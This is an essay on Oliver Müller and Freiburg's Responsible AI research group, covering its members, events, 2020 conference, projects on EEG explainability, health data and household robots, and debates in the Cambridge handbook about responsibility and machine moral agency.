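# Oliver Müller and the Responsible AI Research Group in Freiburg

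## The Freiburg group: its members, aims and events

Oliver Müller is a philosopher of technology at the University of Freiburg in south-west Germany. In autumn 2018 he started a research group on responsible artificial intelligence with three colleagues, the lawyer Silja Vöneky, the neuroethicist Philipp Kellmeyer and the roboticist Wolfram Burgard. The group was based at the Freiburg Institute for Advanced Studies (FRIAS), which brings together researchers from the university and guests. "Responsible AI" means, roughly, AI that people develop, use and govern in line with human rights, ethics and law, though the four thought its exact meaning still had to be worked out. They organized lectures, held an international online conference in June 2020 and edited a Cambridge handbook published in 2022.

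(Two notes on names. The handbook has "Mueller" and "Voeneky" where Freiburg writes "Müller" and "Vöneky". And Oliver Müller is not Vincent C. Müller, the philosopher of AI in Erlangen.)

### The members

Müller studied philosophy and modern German literature in Heidelberg, Hamburg, Venice and Berlin, took his doctorate at Berlin's Humboldt University in 2005 and then moved to Freiburg. According to the University of Freiburg's *Heisenberg Professorship for Oliver Müller* (2017), the senate agreed in 2017 to create a post for him in the philosophy of technology and philosophical anthropology, the study of what human beings are and how they understand themselves. The German Research Foundation (DFG) pays for Heisenberg professorships for five years, after which a good evaluation can make them permanent. FRIAS's *Prof. Dr. Oliver Müller* also lists ethics among his fields, and neurotechnology,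 synthetic biology and reproductive medicine among the technologies he has written about.

*The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Voeneky, Kellmeyer and colleagues) describes the other three. Vöneky is a professor of public international law and comparative law who has sat on the German Ethics Council and advised the Foreign Office. Kellmeyer is a neurologist whose work includes the clinical use of brain–computer interfaces, devices that record brain activity and turn it into commands for a machine. Burgard holds the Leibniz Prize, Germany's most prestigious research award, and co-wrote the textbook *Probabilistic Robotics*.

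Müller, Kellmeyer and Burgard already knew each other's work from BrainLinks-BrainTools, a Freiburg research cluster on the links between machines and the brain. Burgard was the cluster's speaker. Vöneky came from outside it, but she and Kellmeyer had discussed the commercial use of brain data together in May 2018 at re:publica, a Berlin conference on digital society. This background probably explains why the group focuses so much on neurotechnology, although its name mentions only AI.

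### From research focus to Saltus group

The four began as the FRIAS "research focus" for the academic year 2018/19. They presented their work plan and key ideas at a kick-off event on 23 October 2018. The research focus then grew into a Saltus group, a team the university funds under a programme for interdisciplinary research. FRIAS's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* lists the programme's criteria as outstanding scientific performance and great potential for innovation.

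The date of the changeover is unclear. In their *Acknowledgements*, the handbook's editors thank FRIAS for supporting a Saltus group from 2018 to 2021, a period that includes the first year. Müller's own fellowship at FRIAS ran from March 2019 to December 2021. The DFG seems to have provided at least part of the money. The editors give a DFG project number, and the University of Freiburg's *Ongoing and Completed Externally Funded Projects*, a list of Müller's grants, shows the DFG as funder of both the research focus and the Saltus group.

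The members began by dividing the subject among three disciplines. The lawyers were to examine national and international legislation, treaties, non-binding norms and codes of conduct, and ask whether these are enough to govern dealings between people and intelligent systems and to determine who is liable when something goes wrong. The engineers were to study software and hardware mechanisms that protect the users of intelligent programs and robots. The philosophers were to ask how these technologies affect ethical theories and the concepts of agency and action. Agency is the capacity to act, and on the standard view a being has it if its intentions cause its behaviour. A self-driving car that brakes for a child is hard to explain on that view, because the braking looks like an action but it is unclear whose intention caused it.

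### The aim, and the two kinds of AI it opposes

The group's stated aim was a framework for the development and use of AI that is "ethically, legally and politically viable and sustainable" and still leaves room for social innovation and progress. According to the University of Freiburg's *Responsible AI*, this framework was to be an alternative to both the "largely unregulated", "disruptive" AI of big technology companies and the "dystopic AI" that serves social control and coercion.

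The group built its work on responsibility rather than on, say, safety or fairness. BrainLinks-BrainTools' *Responsible AI* says that responsibility anchors innovation in AI to human rights, ethics and human flourishing, though the members did not argue the point there at length. The concept plausibly suits a mixed team, since lawyers ask who is liable, philosophers ask who acted, and engineers ask who could have stepped in. It also points to a person or an institution even when a machine carried out the act. Vöneky came close to saying this in July 2019, when the *Badische Zeitung* ran an interview with her on autonomous weapons under a headline warning of a great danger of a "responsibility gap", meaning harm for which nobody has to answer.

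The contrast with companies and coercion is harder to defend as it stands. The members named no company or government and gave no example of either kind of AI. They also identified "disruptive AI" by who has it, the big companies, regardless of what they do with it, but "dystopic AI" by how a state or anyone else uses the technology. As worded, they condemn big companies more or less wholesale, but states only for what some of them do.

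The best evidence for testing this claim comes from speakers at the group's own conference, whose summaries are in the University of Freiburg's *Abstracts* (2020). Two of them give some support to what it says about companies. Volker Stollorz of the Science Media Center Germany said that advanced research had moved into huge private corporations, leaving universities less able to understand the risks. Stefan Thomas, a competition lawyer in Tübingen, described how pricing and trading software could collude without any firm having arranged it, which cartel law may not cover. But "largely unregulated" was already too strong for Europe in 2020. Boris Paal, a Freiburg lawyer, described the substantial limits that European data protection law places on AI's use of personal data.

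States fit the scheme even less neatly. Haksoo Ko from Seoul described how South Korea traced Covid-19 contacts by pooling phone locations, card payments, camera footage, immigration records and transit passes in one central authority. A democracy was using the tools one would expect in a system of social control, but under a legal mandate and against an epidemic. Weixing Shen of Tsinghua University reported that China's science ministry had issued governance principles in June 2019 with "Developing Responsible AI" in the title. Shen gave responsible AI two goals, keeping the technology secure and controllable and spreading its benefits to everyone, and few in Freiburg would object to either. If the Chinese government and the Freiburg group can both use the phrase, it does not by itself separate good AI from dystopic AI. That depends on what backs the phrase, such as enforceable human rights.

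The contrast is reasonable as a warning about two dangers, but it is a poor description of who does what, and it flatters Europe by implying that the third way is found there. Jens-Peter Schneider, a Freiburg specialist in European administrative law, told the conference that it would be superficial to speak of "the" European approach, since views differ between member states and social groups. The institute that Vöneky heads later removed the passage from its University of Freiburg page, *Responsible AI*, without giving a reason. Voeneky, Kellmeyer and colleagues (2022) still use the word "disruptive" in the handbook's *Introduction*, but they apply it to AI in general and set AI's risks beside its benefits without mentioning a corporate camp or a coercive one.

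### Lectures, 2018 and 2019

Vöneky's institute keeps the fullest list of the group's events. Most of the entries are her own talks, some of them from 2016 and 2017, before the group existed. Müller appears in one entry, but the list is a poor measure of how much he did, since nobody seems to have kept a comparable one for him.

At one of the group's events, in November 2018, Burgard and Benedikt Wolfers, a lawyer from Berlin, discussed the technical and legal problems of autonomous vehicles. The following month Johanna Thoma, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, spoke on the precautionary principle as a tool for managing the risks of new technologies. In April 2019 Kellmeyer and Vöneky held a two-day workshop on brain data and consumer protection with the ethicist Marcello Ienca. That June Marcus Willaschek, a philosopher from Frankfurt, lectured on AI and free will.

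Müller's one entry is for the Saturday University, a public lecture series that dealt with the digital revolution in summer 2019. All four members spoke there on the responsible handling of AI, with the subtitle "A European way?". The institute lists the talk twice, on 21 June without Müller and on 22 June with him. The second date is surely right, as 22 June was the Saturday. The question mark in the subtitle is a small departure from the group's statement of aims, which had presented the European alternative as the plan rather than as something to discuss.

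### The conference of June 2020

The largest event was "Global Perspectives on Responsible AI", on 25 and 26 June 2020, which the group organised with the Freiburg unit of ELLIS, a European network of AI research centres. The pandemic had ruled out a meeting in Freiburg. After some hesitation, the organisers asked the speakers about moving the event online, and did so when an overwhelming majority agreed. BrainLinks-BrainTools' *Conference rooms remain closed but* reports 40 lectures, discussions and interviews, more than 120 registrations from over 20 countries, and at least 40 people present at any time.

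The conference programme, in the University of Freiburg's *Conference Global Perspectives on Responsible AI 2020* (2020), has 35 speakers and panellists, excluding chairs and those giving welcomes. Of these, 17 worked in Germany and nine outside Europe: four in the United States, two in Australia, and one each in China, South Korea and Mexico. The ELLIS network had also promised participants from Africa in its announcement, *Global perspectives on responsible AI*, but no speaker came from an African institution. Subjects ranged from fair algorithms and liability law to the ultimate risks from advanced AI, the topic of an interview with Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk.

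Müller chaired both sessions on the Friday morning. The first was about whether pressing problems of AI call for "New Ethics and New Law", and each of the three speakers argued that a familiar idea does not apply to AI.

- Ralf Poscher, a legal scholar at a Max Planck Institute in Freiburg, took up data protection. The usual approach asks of each processing of personal data whether it is justified, which is hard to answer when nobody can see what an AI system does with the data. Poscher proposed to treat data protection as a reinforcement of every other fundamental right against the general dangers of digital processing. A court or regulator would then look at the whole system and ask how well its safeguards avert those dangers, and could do so even where the system is opaque.
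- Christoph Durt, a philosopher then in Vienna, attacked the habit of seeing AI either as a tool or as a rival being to compare with humans, as the Turing test does. On his view, what makes something AI in the first place is how hardware, people, data and the world of human experience relate to each other.
- Tatjana Hörnle, a criminal lawyer, discussed self-driving cars that must either kill several people or swerve and kill one. Many writers borrow the rules for human drivers, for example that it is better to stay passive than to act with deadly results. Hörnle thought this made no sense for a programmer, who decides long before any accident. The reason is presumably that a programmer cannot stay passive: an instruction to hold the course is as much a decision as an instruction to swerve.

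Durt's talk comes closest to the question the group had set for philosophy, because it bears on whether one can speak separately of the machine's action and the person's.

The second session was on whether, and how, to limit autonomous weapons. Müller had taken part in a related 2018 project with Penn State on philosophy in the age of new wars. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, argued for a ban. He said that thirty states had called for one and that six in ten people in a poll of 26 countries opposed such weapons. His moral argument was that machines have no compassion and are unfit to decide who lives and who dies. He answered the objection that robots would fight more cleanly than soldiers by saying that nobody knows how to program ethics, and that wars take place among civilians, so robots would not simply be fighting other robots.

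Markus Wagner, a lawyer at the University of Wollongong, was less enthusiastic about a ban, which he counted among the "arguably unrealistic" options. He asked how the law of armed conflict could work when software picks the target. That law requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and use proportionate force, and if the software gets this wrong, it is unclear which commander is accountable. Alex Leveringhaus, a political philosopher at Surrey, examined three objections to the weapons, based on dignity, responsibility and distance. He also warned that whether people accept or reject autonomous weapons depends largely on how they define them.

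Leveringhaus's warning seems the most useful of the three for judging the other two. Walsh's example of an autonomous weapon already in service was a Turkish drone that can identify and track a person by their face and kill them, but on a narrower definition that drone might not count. Walsh's claim about programming ethics also needs qualifying. The day before, the Freiburg computer scientist Bernhard Nebel reported that his team had written several moral principles into planning software, including utilitarianism and the rule to do no harm, though checking a plan against most of them was computationally demanding. A moral principle can therefore be programmed, but Walsh's point still holds for the questions of which principle a weapon should follow and whether following it would make the weapon fit to kill.

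Müller chaired a session, which does not indicate his own views, and his published comment afterwards was about the meeting's format. He told BrainLinks-BrainTools that the group was so pleased with the online meeting that they were "almost a little afraid" it would shape future exchanges too, which would be a pity for Freiburg as a place to meet. Kellmeyer said that shaping AI is a task for all of society. The organisers were already planning a conference volume, which became the Cambridge handbook.

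### After the conference

In December 2020 the Cologne philosopher Wilfried Hinsch gave a talk on statistical profiling and fairness. The handbook followed in October 2022 and is the last work that all four are known to have done together. The newest entries on the page of Vöneky's institute date from January 2024 and cover her own activities, including a workshop on fairness and AI at FRIAS. These dates do not show that the group has ended. FRIAS still refers readers to the group's website for current activities, and the University of Freiburg's page *Prof. Dr. Oliver Müller* lists his membership under current projects, next to ReScaLe, a robotics project that runs until 2028.

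The members no longer all work in Freiburg. Burgard had moved to the Technical University of Nuremberg by the time the handbook appeared. Kellmeyer became a junior professor for responsible data science at Mannheim, as Leger (2023) reported in *AI and responsibility*. Vöneky was still in Freiburg as of her last entries in 2024.

Müller is still a professor of philosophy there, and an investigator at livMatS, a research cluster on materials with lifelike properties. He still speaks about AI in public. At a recent evening event in Ebnet, on the edge of Freiburg, he talked to more than 80 people about the badly paid clickworkers who check AI's output, the energy AI consumes, and the worry that people who leave their writing to machines give up part of their thinking. The University of Freiburg's *Spotlight* reported that the audience was noticeably more optimistic than he was.

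## Trust and explanation in the group's research projects

In August 2018, two months before the group's kick-off event, Kellmeyer and Müller published "Social robots in rehabilitation: A question of trust" in the journal *Science Robotics*, with Ronit Feingold-Polak and Shelly Levy-Tzedek of Ben-Gurion University in Israel. The article is about robots that help patients recover from strokes and similar illnesses. These robots lead patients through repeated exercises, talk to them and comment on how they are doing, for instance by congratulating someone who has sorted coloured beakers correctly.

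The University of Freiburg's *Robots as Tools and Partners in Rehabilitation* (2018) ties trust to safety, and safety above all to whether the patient can predict what the robot will do. It also says that patient and robot need shared goals. According to FRIAS's *Social robots in rehabilitation*, the robot has to interpret and predict the patient's movements, recognise the patient's emotional and mental state, and adjust the therapy to fit. The authors expect such robots to take over repetitive work from therapists, but not to replace them.

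These demands are in tension because a robot that adapts to its patient will behave differently on the patient's bad days than on good ones, which makes it harder to predict. The solution is probably for patients to predict the robot's aims instead of its exact movements. A patient does not need to know which exercise comes next if she knows that the robot will make the exercises easier when she tires. That would also explain why shared goals matter so much to the authors.

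Trust may not be the right target, since a patient can trust a bad robot. In the follow-up review *Trust in socially assistive robots*, Langer, Feingold-Polak and colleagues, including Müller and Kellmeyer, noted that researchers had studied trust in automation such as self-driving cars, but not in social robots for rehabilitation. *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation* (2022), which builds on that review, lists human-like gestures and facial expressions among the requirements for a trusted robot partner. A smile may well make a patient trust a robot more without making the robot any safer.

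*Neurorehabilitation robotics* (2023) argues for studying trust among patient, robot and therapist together, because little is known about how a robot affects trust between patient and therapist. This seems a fair amendment to the account given by Müller and his co-authors, since they want robots to assist therapists.

### AI-Trust and its EEG system

The group returned to the subject of trust with AI-Trust, a project on medical diagnosis that began in 2020 with money from the Baden-Württemberg Foundation. The plan was to build DeepEEG, a deep-learning system to help doctors read EEGs. In February 2020, a panel chose ten projects for the foundation's programme on responsible AI, according to the University of Tübingen's *Artificial Intelligence, Trustworthiness and Explainability*, and AI-Trust was probably one of them.

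An EEG (electroencephalogram) is a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. A neurologist reads it as a set of wavy lines and looks for patterns that can indicate disease, such as unusually slow waves over the temples. A 20-minute recording from 21 electrodes, each taking 250 measurements a second, contains about 6.3 million numbers. A deep-learning network classifies a recording by passing these numbers through many layers of arithmetic, using weights adjusted by training on thousands of earlier recordings. Anyone with access to the network can inspect the weights, but no single weight corresponds to anything a neurologist would recognise.

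In the University of Freiburg's *AI-Trust (2020-2024)*, the team accepts black-box neural networks in some fields but wants transparency in medicine, so that clinicians can understand a system's decisions and "ultimately validate and accept its recommendations". Researchers had already developed several methods for looking inside these networks, but nobody had compared them systematically, and it was unclear which would help a doctor reading an EEG.

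Ball, Bödecker and Burgard led the sub-project that was to build the system. Tonio Ball and Joschka Bödecker are Freiburg researchers whose work includes applying machine learning to brain signals. Müller, Kellmeyer and Vöneky led the other two sub-projects, one on the concepts and one on the ethical, legal and social analysis. The University of Freiburg's list of Müller's grants includes only the conceptual sub-project, so he may have done most of his work on that one.

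### Four terms and one wrong diagnosis

The conceptual sub-project dealt with interpretability, explainability and trustworthiness, and the project description adds comprehensibility. The description does not define these terms, and their usage varies a good deal between authors. An invented case helps to distinguish them. Suppose the system classifies a recording as healthy when the patient has had a small stroke. It also highlights the ten seconds that most influenced this result, and the doctor sees a slow drift there at the electrodes above the eyes.

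- Explainability is how far someone can give reasons for a particular output. The doctor has part of a reason. She knows where the evidence was, but not why a drift there should count as a sign of health.
- Interpretability is how far people can understand the model's workings in general. For that, she would need to know whether the network treats forehead drifts as healthy in all patients, and one highlighted trace cannot settle it.
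- Comprehensibility depends on the reader as well. An experienced neurologist might recognise the drift as eye movement, while a junior colleague might see only a coloured band.
- Trustworthiness is whether the system deserves reliance for a given use. The highlight does not make a wrong diagnosis any better, though it may give the neurologist grounds to overrule it.

The junior colleague is the one to worry about, because the coloured band may reassure him. Conversely, a system that nobody understands could still deserve reliance if it had an excellent record with patients like the one being treated.

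### What one EEG network learned

*Deep learning with convolutional neural networks for decoding and visualization of EEG* (2017) had already proposed networks that highlight the parts of a recording that mattered most for a decision. Explaining the whole network is harder. After AI-Trust had ended, Ball attempted it with Robin Schirrmeister, a colleague in Freiburg.

In *New avenues for understanding what deep networks learn from EEG*, Schirrmeister and Ball (2025) used 2,993 EEG recordings from a hospital in Philadelphia, each labelled "pathological" or "non-pathological". They call explanations of single predictions "local" interpretability and explanations of the whole network "global" interpretability, so "interpretability" here covers both of the first two terms above. Their main network classified 85.5% of the 276 test recordings correctly and got about 40 wrong.

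They designed this network so that it can run backwards. Many of its layers split their input into two parts, x₁ and x₂. Such a layer leaves x₂ alone and adds to x₁ some function of x₂:

y₁ = x₁ + f(x₂), y₂ = x₂

Subtraction undoes the step, since x₁ = y₁ − f(y₂). The function f can be as complicated as one likes, because nobody ever has to invert it. The full network maps each two-second piece of EEG to a point in an abstract space, where healthy pieces are meant to gather around one centre and pathological pieces around another. To classify a new piece x, it compares how probable x is under each group:

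p(healthy | x) = p(x | healthy) / [p(x | healthy) + p(x | pathological)]

Running the network backwards from one of the centres then produces a typical healthy or typical pathological EEG, which people can look at.

Schirrmeister and Ball also built a much smaller network that they could display in full. It measures how closely a signal resembles each of 64 one-second wave patterns and weighs up the results. They trained it to imitate the large network, and it gave the same answer in 88.8% of cases. In the other cases, about one in nine, an explanation based on the small network would describe a decision that the large one did not make.

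Most of what Schirrmeister and Ball found was familiar, such as slow waves over the temples in pathological recordings. Unexpectedly, very slow drifts, below half a cycle per second, were larger at the forehead in healthy people. A network trained only on these frequencies was still right 75.4% of the time. They suggest that ill patients may have less control over their eye muscles and so move their eyes less, though they want more research on this. If they are right, the network partly relies on eye movements instead of brain activity, and the doctor in the invented case would have good reason to discount the highlighted drift.

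An explanation that doctors find easy to understand can also be unreliable. In *Brain age revisited* (2024), Gemein, Schirrmeister and colleagues, including Bödecker and Ball, trained a network to estimate people's age from healthy EEGs, with an average error of 6.6 years. Any doctor can understand what it means for a patient's brain to look older than the patient is. But the gap between estimated and real age separated healthy from pathological recordings only about 61% of the time, compared with 86% or more for networks that classified the EEG directly. Unexpectedly, the network also underestimated the age of patients with pathological EEGs by about five years.

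Neither paper is clearly a product of AI-Trust. Schirrmeister and Ball acknowledge funding from the DFG and the federal research ministry, and they did not test their pictures on doctors.

The project's list of selected publications is mostly legal. Daniel Becker, D. Feuerstack and N. Hertz wrote about the drafts of the EU's AI law, and Feuerstack also wrote two articles on what human rights require of AI, one about transparency and one about medicine. Vöneky and the mathematician Thorsten Schmidt wrote on how to regulate high-risk AI. Müller appears as an editor of the Cambridge handbook and co-author of its chapter on brain–computer interfaces, but the list includes nothing by him on the four terms his sub-project was meant to clarify. No title on the list refers to a test of DeepEEG with clinicians, and no report of one seems to have appeared elsewhere. A law institute keeps the list,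 so it may well omit technical papers, but it would be strange to leave out a clinical test, which would have been the project's most important result.

### Embedded ethics and law

AI-Trust used "embedded ethics and law", a method in which ethicists and lawyers work with the engineers while the system is being developed. BrainLinks-BrainTools' *In AI we trust?* adds that the design was meant to take account of the values, rights and concerns of patients and doctors, including patients' autonomy.

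The main argument for working this way is that engineers make important choices early, when they may not look like ethical choices. The labels on the Philadelphia recordings, for example, group epilepsy, stroke and Alzheimer's disease together as "pathological". A network trained on them can show a doctor that something is wrong but not what, and adding an explanation at the end will not change that. Someone who asked at the start what a patient gains from such a result might have pushed for finer labels, whereas a reviewer who sees only the finished system can do little about them.

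The team hoped explanations would foster trust, but one objection is that they can raise trust without justifying it. In the user study in *XAI4EEG*, people checked the outputs of a system that detects epileptic seizures, under time pressure meant to imitate a clinic. They needed substantially less time and reported more trust and confidence with the system's visual explanations than with more standard plots. The same results could occur if the explanations made people agree with the system less critically, so it matters more whether they still caught the wrong outputs.

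Defenders can reply that explanations are mainly for inspecting a model before it is used on a ward. Schirrmeister and Ball note that researchers disagree about using explanations to create trust in single predictions, but broadly agree that they help find new signs of disease and expose models that rely on inappropriate shortcuts. The forehead drifts support this. The reply works, but it gives up much of what AI-Trust had promised, which was help for a clinician considering a particular recommendation.

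Whether the explanations help neurologists recognize the system's errors needs to be tested, because a questionnaire about trust cannot show it. One could give neurologists a hundred recordings with the system's verdicts, 15 of them wrong, and show the explanations to only half of the neurologists. The explanations would be useful if those who saw them overruled more of the wrong verdicts without rejecting more of the right ones.

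The other objection is that ethicists are less independent when they share a grant with engineers and hope to publish with them, because they have reasons not to tell the engineers to stop. AI-Trust had a version of this problem. In 2018 the University of Freiburg listed Ball's laboratory as Kellmeyer's address, and two years later Kellmeyer was helping to lead the ethical analysis of a system that Ball was helping to build. Nothing suggests that he was lenient, but an outsider would be right to ask whether he was.

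Outsiders keep their independence, but they often arrive late and know less. Vöneky and Müller were professors in other faculties and had little to lose by objecting, and the money came from a foundation, not from a company with a product to sell. These points make embedded advice credible, but they do not make the adviser an independent judge of the system. It is probably sensible to have both ethicists inside the project to shape the system and someone without a stake in it to decide whether it is fit for use. None of AI-Trust's three sub-projects had anyone in the second role. The case for the method would also be stronger if the team had described a design decision that the ethicists or lawyers changed, but no title on the publication list suggests that it did.

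### Health data and household robots

DaDuHealth, which ran from July 2020 to June 2023, dealt with research on health data from hospitals and from the apps and fitness trackers that people use at home. The federal research ministry funded the project, which aimed to recommend rules for who may use such data and how. According to the University of Freiburg's *DaDuHealth*, Vöneky led the legal sub-project, Kellmeyer the one on clinical data, and Müller the one on communication and outreach.

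Others wrote most of the publications. Becker wrote on the special treatment of research in European data protection law, and Onur Seddig on the opportunities and risks of anonymizing data. A team at ITAS, an institute for technology assessment in Karlsruhe, studied people who track their own health. ITAS's *Data Access and Data Use in Medical Institutional and Consumer Health Settings* lists articles on them from 2023 and 2025.

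For its public events, DaDuHealth relied on Nexus Experiments, a Freiburg platform that brings researchers, artists and the public together. Müller had headed the platform's team since 2012, and by March 2018 they had put on almost 60 events, according to the University of Freiburg's *Neurotechnology, art and ethic* (2018). At DataWonderland, their festival on health data, the team asked visitors, for example, whether their doctor or their smartphone knows more about their health.

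ReScaLe is a larger project on robots that learn household tasks by watching people. BrainLinks-BrainTools' *Carl Zeiss Foundation funds Freiburg research project on learning assistance robots* (2021) announced five million euros in funding over six years, with Burgard in charge. Bödecker now leads the project. The robots practise tasks such as setting a table and sorting objects in several kitchens with different layouts, so that the engineers can learn how to transfer a skill to a new room without retraining.

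The project's best-known publication so far is probably *Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning* (Londoño, Hurtado and colleagues, 2022), a survey that was later featured on the cover of the *Proceedings of the IEEE*, an engineering journal. Kellmeyer and Vöneky are co-authors, but Müller is not. The survey explains how a robot that learns from human examples can pick up prejudices nobody intended. A robot that learns to move through a crowd by copying people who give men more room than women may do the same, even if the engineers never gave it anyone's gender, because the way people walk can reveal it. As in the EEG project, engineers who cannot interpret the model will struggle to find out why it treats people differently.

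Müller's role in ReScaLe is uncertain. His university profile and list of grants both include the project without stating his role, and the University of Freiburg's *ReScaLe* lists seven principal investigators, including Kellmeyer and Vöneky but not Müller. His most likely link is through Nexus Experiments, which runs the project's work on public engagement and on why people accept robots.

At one workshop, the researchers built a prototype from everyday materials, and one of them played the robot while the others interacted with it. This is a cheap way to find out whether people can predict what a machine will do, a condition of trust according to the 2018 article. The Nexus team is also developing a video game for young people and, according to the University of Freiburg's *Technology acceptance research and outreach*, studying how healthcare workers in Germany, Colombia and the United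 States think and feel about working with robots.

Acceptance of a robot, like trust in one, can be misplaced. ReScaLe's planners seem to have recognized this at least partly. One of their four research questions, in the University of Freiburg's *ReScaLe Project*, is how knowledge can pass from the public to scientists as well as the other way round. The clearest sign of success would be engineers changing a robot because of something a nurse told them.

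## What responsibility means in the Cambridge handbook

The conference volume appeared online on 28 October 2022 as *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, and it is free to read. Its 28 chapters are divided into eight parts, which cover foundations, governance, liability, fairness, data, companies, medicine, and security and war.

Eighteen of the handbook's 28 chapters have an author whom the group had announced as a speaker or panellist in its programme, *Global Perspectives on Responsible AI 2020* (Saltus Group Responsible AI, 2020). Some changed their subject. The Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse was due to speak on AI regulation in the United States but wrote about democracy. Of the three speakers in Müller's session on autonomous weapons, only Leveringhaus contributed, so the book has no chapter by Walsh, who had argued for a ban. Four of the other ten chapters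 were written or co-written by an editor, including the one on brain–computer interfaces by Müller and Boris Essmann.

Voeneky, Müller and their two co-editors all signed the introduction, so readers can't tell which parts are Müller's. They want the book to be a basis for spelling out "what could become relevant features of Responsible AI", but they don't define the term themselves. The only thing they say they agree on as editors is that the governance of responsible AI should serve progress, stability and human flourishing, which rules out very little.

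The contributors fill the gap in different ways. Jaan Tallinn and Richard Ngo want AI systems that have no goals of their own and carry out delegated tasks under close supervision. Such a delegate sounds like a mix of the tool and the rival being that Durt rejects. The editors describe the two chapters a few paragraphs apart but don't compare them.

### Six senses of one word

The word "responsible" is also ambiguous. The philosopher Nicole Vincent distinguished six senses of responsibility in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts* (2011). Franklin (2023) used them to read the *Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence* in a review for the journal *Prometheus*.

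An invented case shows how they differ. A florist with a steady income asks a bank for a loan. The bank uses scoring software from an outside supplier. The software gives her a low score because she has moved house three times in two years, and frequent movers in the supplier's data often defaulted. A loan officer confirms the refusal in under a minute, although the florist would have repaid the loan in full.

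- Causal responsibility concerns what brought the refusal about. The software did, but so did the supplier's choice of data. Things can be responsible in this sense, as a storm is for a flood.
- Role responsibility means the duties that come with a position. The supplier should have tested the software on people like the florist, and the officer should look twice at doubtful refusals.
- Capacity responsibility means the abilities people need before others can fairly hold them to account. The officer can reason and choose, but if her screen shows only the score, she cannot see what was wrong with it.
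- Outcome responsibility settles who is to blame. If the bank expects its officers to clear sixty files an hour, most of the blame probably belongs to the managers who set that pace.
- Virtue responsibility is a matter of character. A bank that regularly rechecks its refusals may be a responsible lender even though it got this one wrong. Vincent (2009), in *Responsibility*, separated this from capacity: people praise well-behaved young children as responsible before they have the full capacity, and some adults who have it are irresponsible.
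- Liability responsibility is what someone must do to put things right, such as reconsidering the application or paying the extra interest the florist paid elsewhere.

The senses of responsibility depend on each other. On Vincent's account, people's capacities affect which duties they have and what they can be said to have caused. Blame follows from causes and duties together, and liability from blame and character. The link between blame and liability is looser than the others, because a law can make the bank pay whether or not anyone there was to blame. The "responsibility gap" that Vöneky warned of arises when the cause is clear but nobody had both the duty and the capacity to prevent the harm.

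Franklin finds that the handbook focuses more on liability than on any other sense of responsibility, and that it does not itself distinguish these senses. The first finding is plausible, since a whole part of the book is about liability, but the review does little to establish it. It discusses three chapters under liability, the same number as under each of role, outcome, causal and capacity responsibility. One of the three under liability is Thomas Metzinger's proposal for worldwide safety standards, which is mainly about preventing harm rather than assigning liability for it. Some of the other placements are also forced. Wilfried Hinsch's chapter is about when it is fair to judge people by statistical profiles, which has little to do with whether anyone is capable of bearing blame.

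The second finding is correct, and Franklin does not treat it as a serious complaint. Lawyers, philosophers and a roboticist can't reasonably be expected to adopt one philosopher's vocabulary, so the vagueness in the chapters is acceptable in a book this broad, but in the introduction it is a fault. One page there on the senses of "responsible" would have required nothing from the contributors, and it would have let readers see which chapters disagree and which merely answer different questions. Three of the chapters show how much this matters.

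### Machines as moral agents

In the third chapter, the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn argues that a machine can be a limited kind of moral agent without being responsible for what it does. She defines an artificial moral agent as a system that recognises morally relevant factors and takes them into account in its decisions and actions.

She uses the philosopher James Moor's four-level scale. A digital watch is on the lowest level because it does some good by reminding its owner of an appointment. A cash machine that checks the account before paying out is on the second, since its designers built a value into it. A system on the third level represents the morally relevant facts and works out what to do, much as a chess program represents the pieces and works out a move. The highest level requires consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about things), and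 so far only humans have reached it.

Misselhorn thinks engineers should aim for the third level, and her simplest example is a robot vacuum cleaner with a ladybird in its path. On the standard theory, a reason for acting combines a belief with an attitude in favour of something. The robot can have one state that works like a belief that there is a ladybird ahead and another that works like a wish to spare it. Together, these states make the robot steer round the ladybird. Misselhorn suggests calling them "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", because they involve no consciousness and get their meaning from programmers and users. They are enough for moral agency in a functional sense, but not for moral responsibility, which requires free will and real intentionality.

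The bank's software does not even reach the third level. Misselhorn follows other writers in treating autonomy and ethical sensitivity as separate scales. An autopilot scores high on autonomy and low on ethical sensitivity, and so does a program that refuses loans without taking into account how a refusal affects the applicant.

Misselhorn ends with three guidelines: moral machines should promote human autonomy, they should not decide about life and death, and humans must always take responsibility "in a substantial sense". She acknowledges that the third is hard to meet. A person who supervises a machine may not stay alert for hours, and may know only what the machine reports. It also seems unfair to her to hold users fully responsible because they pressed a button, when the programmers' algorithms did most to determine the result.

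The most serious difficulty is that her account of agency works against this guideline. She calls such systems agents partly because their designers can neither predict nor control every decision, as with programs that play Go better than the people who wrote them. She also says that a responsibility gap arises when nobody intended the harm, foresaw it or could have stopped it. So the better a system qualifies as an agent, the harder it is to find a human responsible for what it does.

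*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) denies that there is a responsibility gap. Someone who keeps a tiger cannot know whom it will bite, but knows that it may bite and has to answer for keeping it. The same reasoning works for the bank, which must have known that it would turn away some sound applicants. It works less well for kinds of harm that nobody had thought of. Misselhorn's guidelines are probably best read as limits on where to use these machines. She would keep them away from life-and-death decisions but can imagine one in a frail person's home, adjusted to how that person weighs privacy against health risks.

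### Deciding for one user or for thousands

If machines are not responsible, they act on behalf of people who are, and it is often unclear which people. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the "moral proxy problem". A self-driving car might stand in for its owner, who would otherwise have been driving, or for the designers and regulators who decide how thousands of cars behave. Thoma shows that when the outcome is uncertain, a decision that is good from one position may not be good from the other.

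In her main example, an automated rescue centre has one team and two accidents. At the first accident the team will certainly save one person. At the second it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The average for the second is higher:

0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 lives

A risk-neutral system, which compares only averages, always sends the team to the second accident. Many people would choose the first to avoid the risk of saving nobody, and Thoma considers that neither irrational nor immoral. She strengthens the point by lowering the chance at the second accident to 34%. The average there is then 1.02 lives saved, so a risk-neutral system still sends the team to it, though it is hard to see what would be wrong with saving one person for certain.

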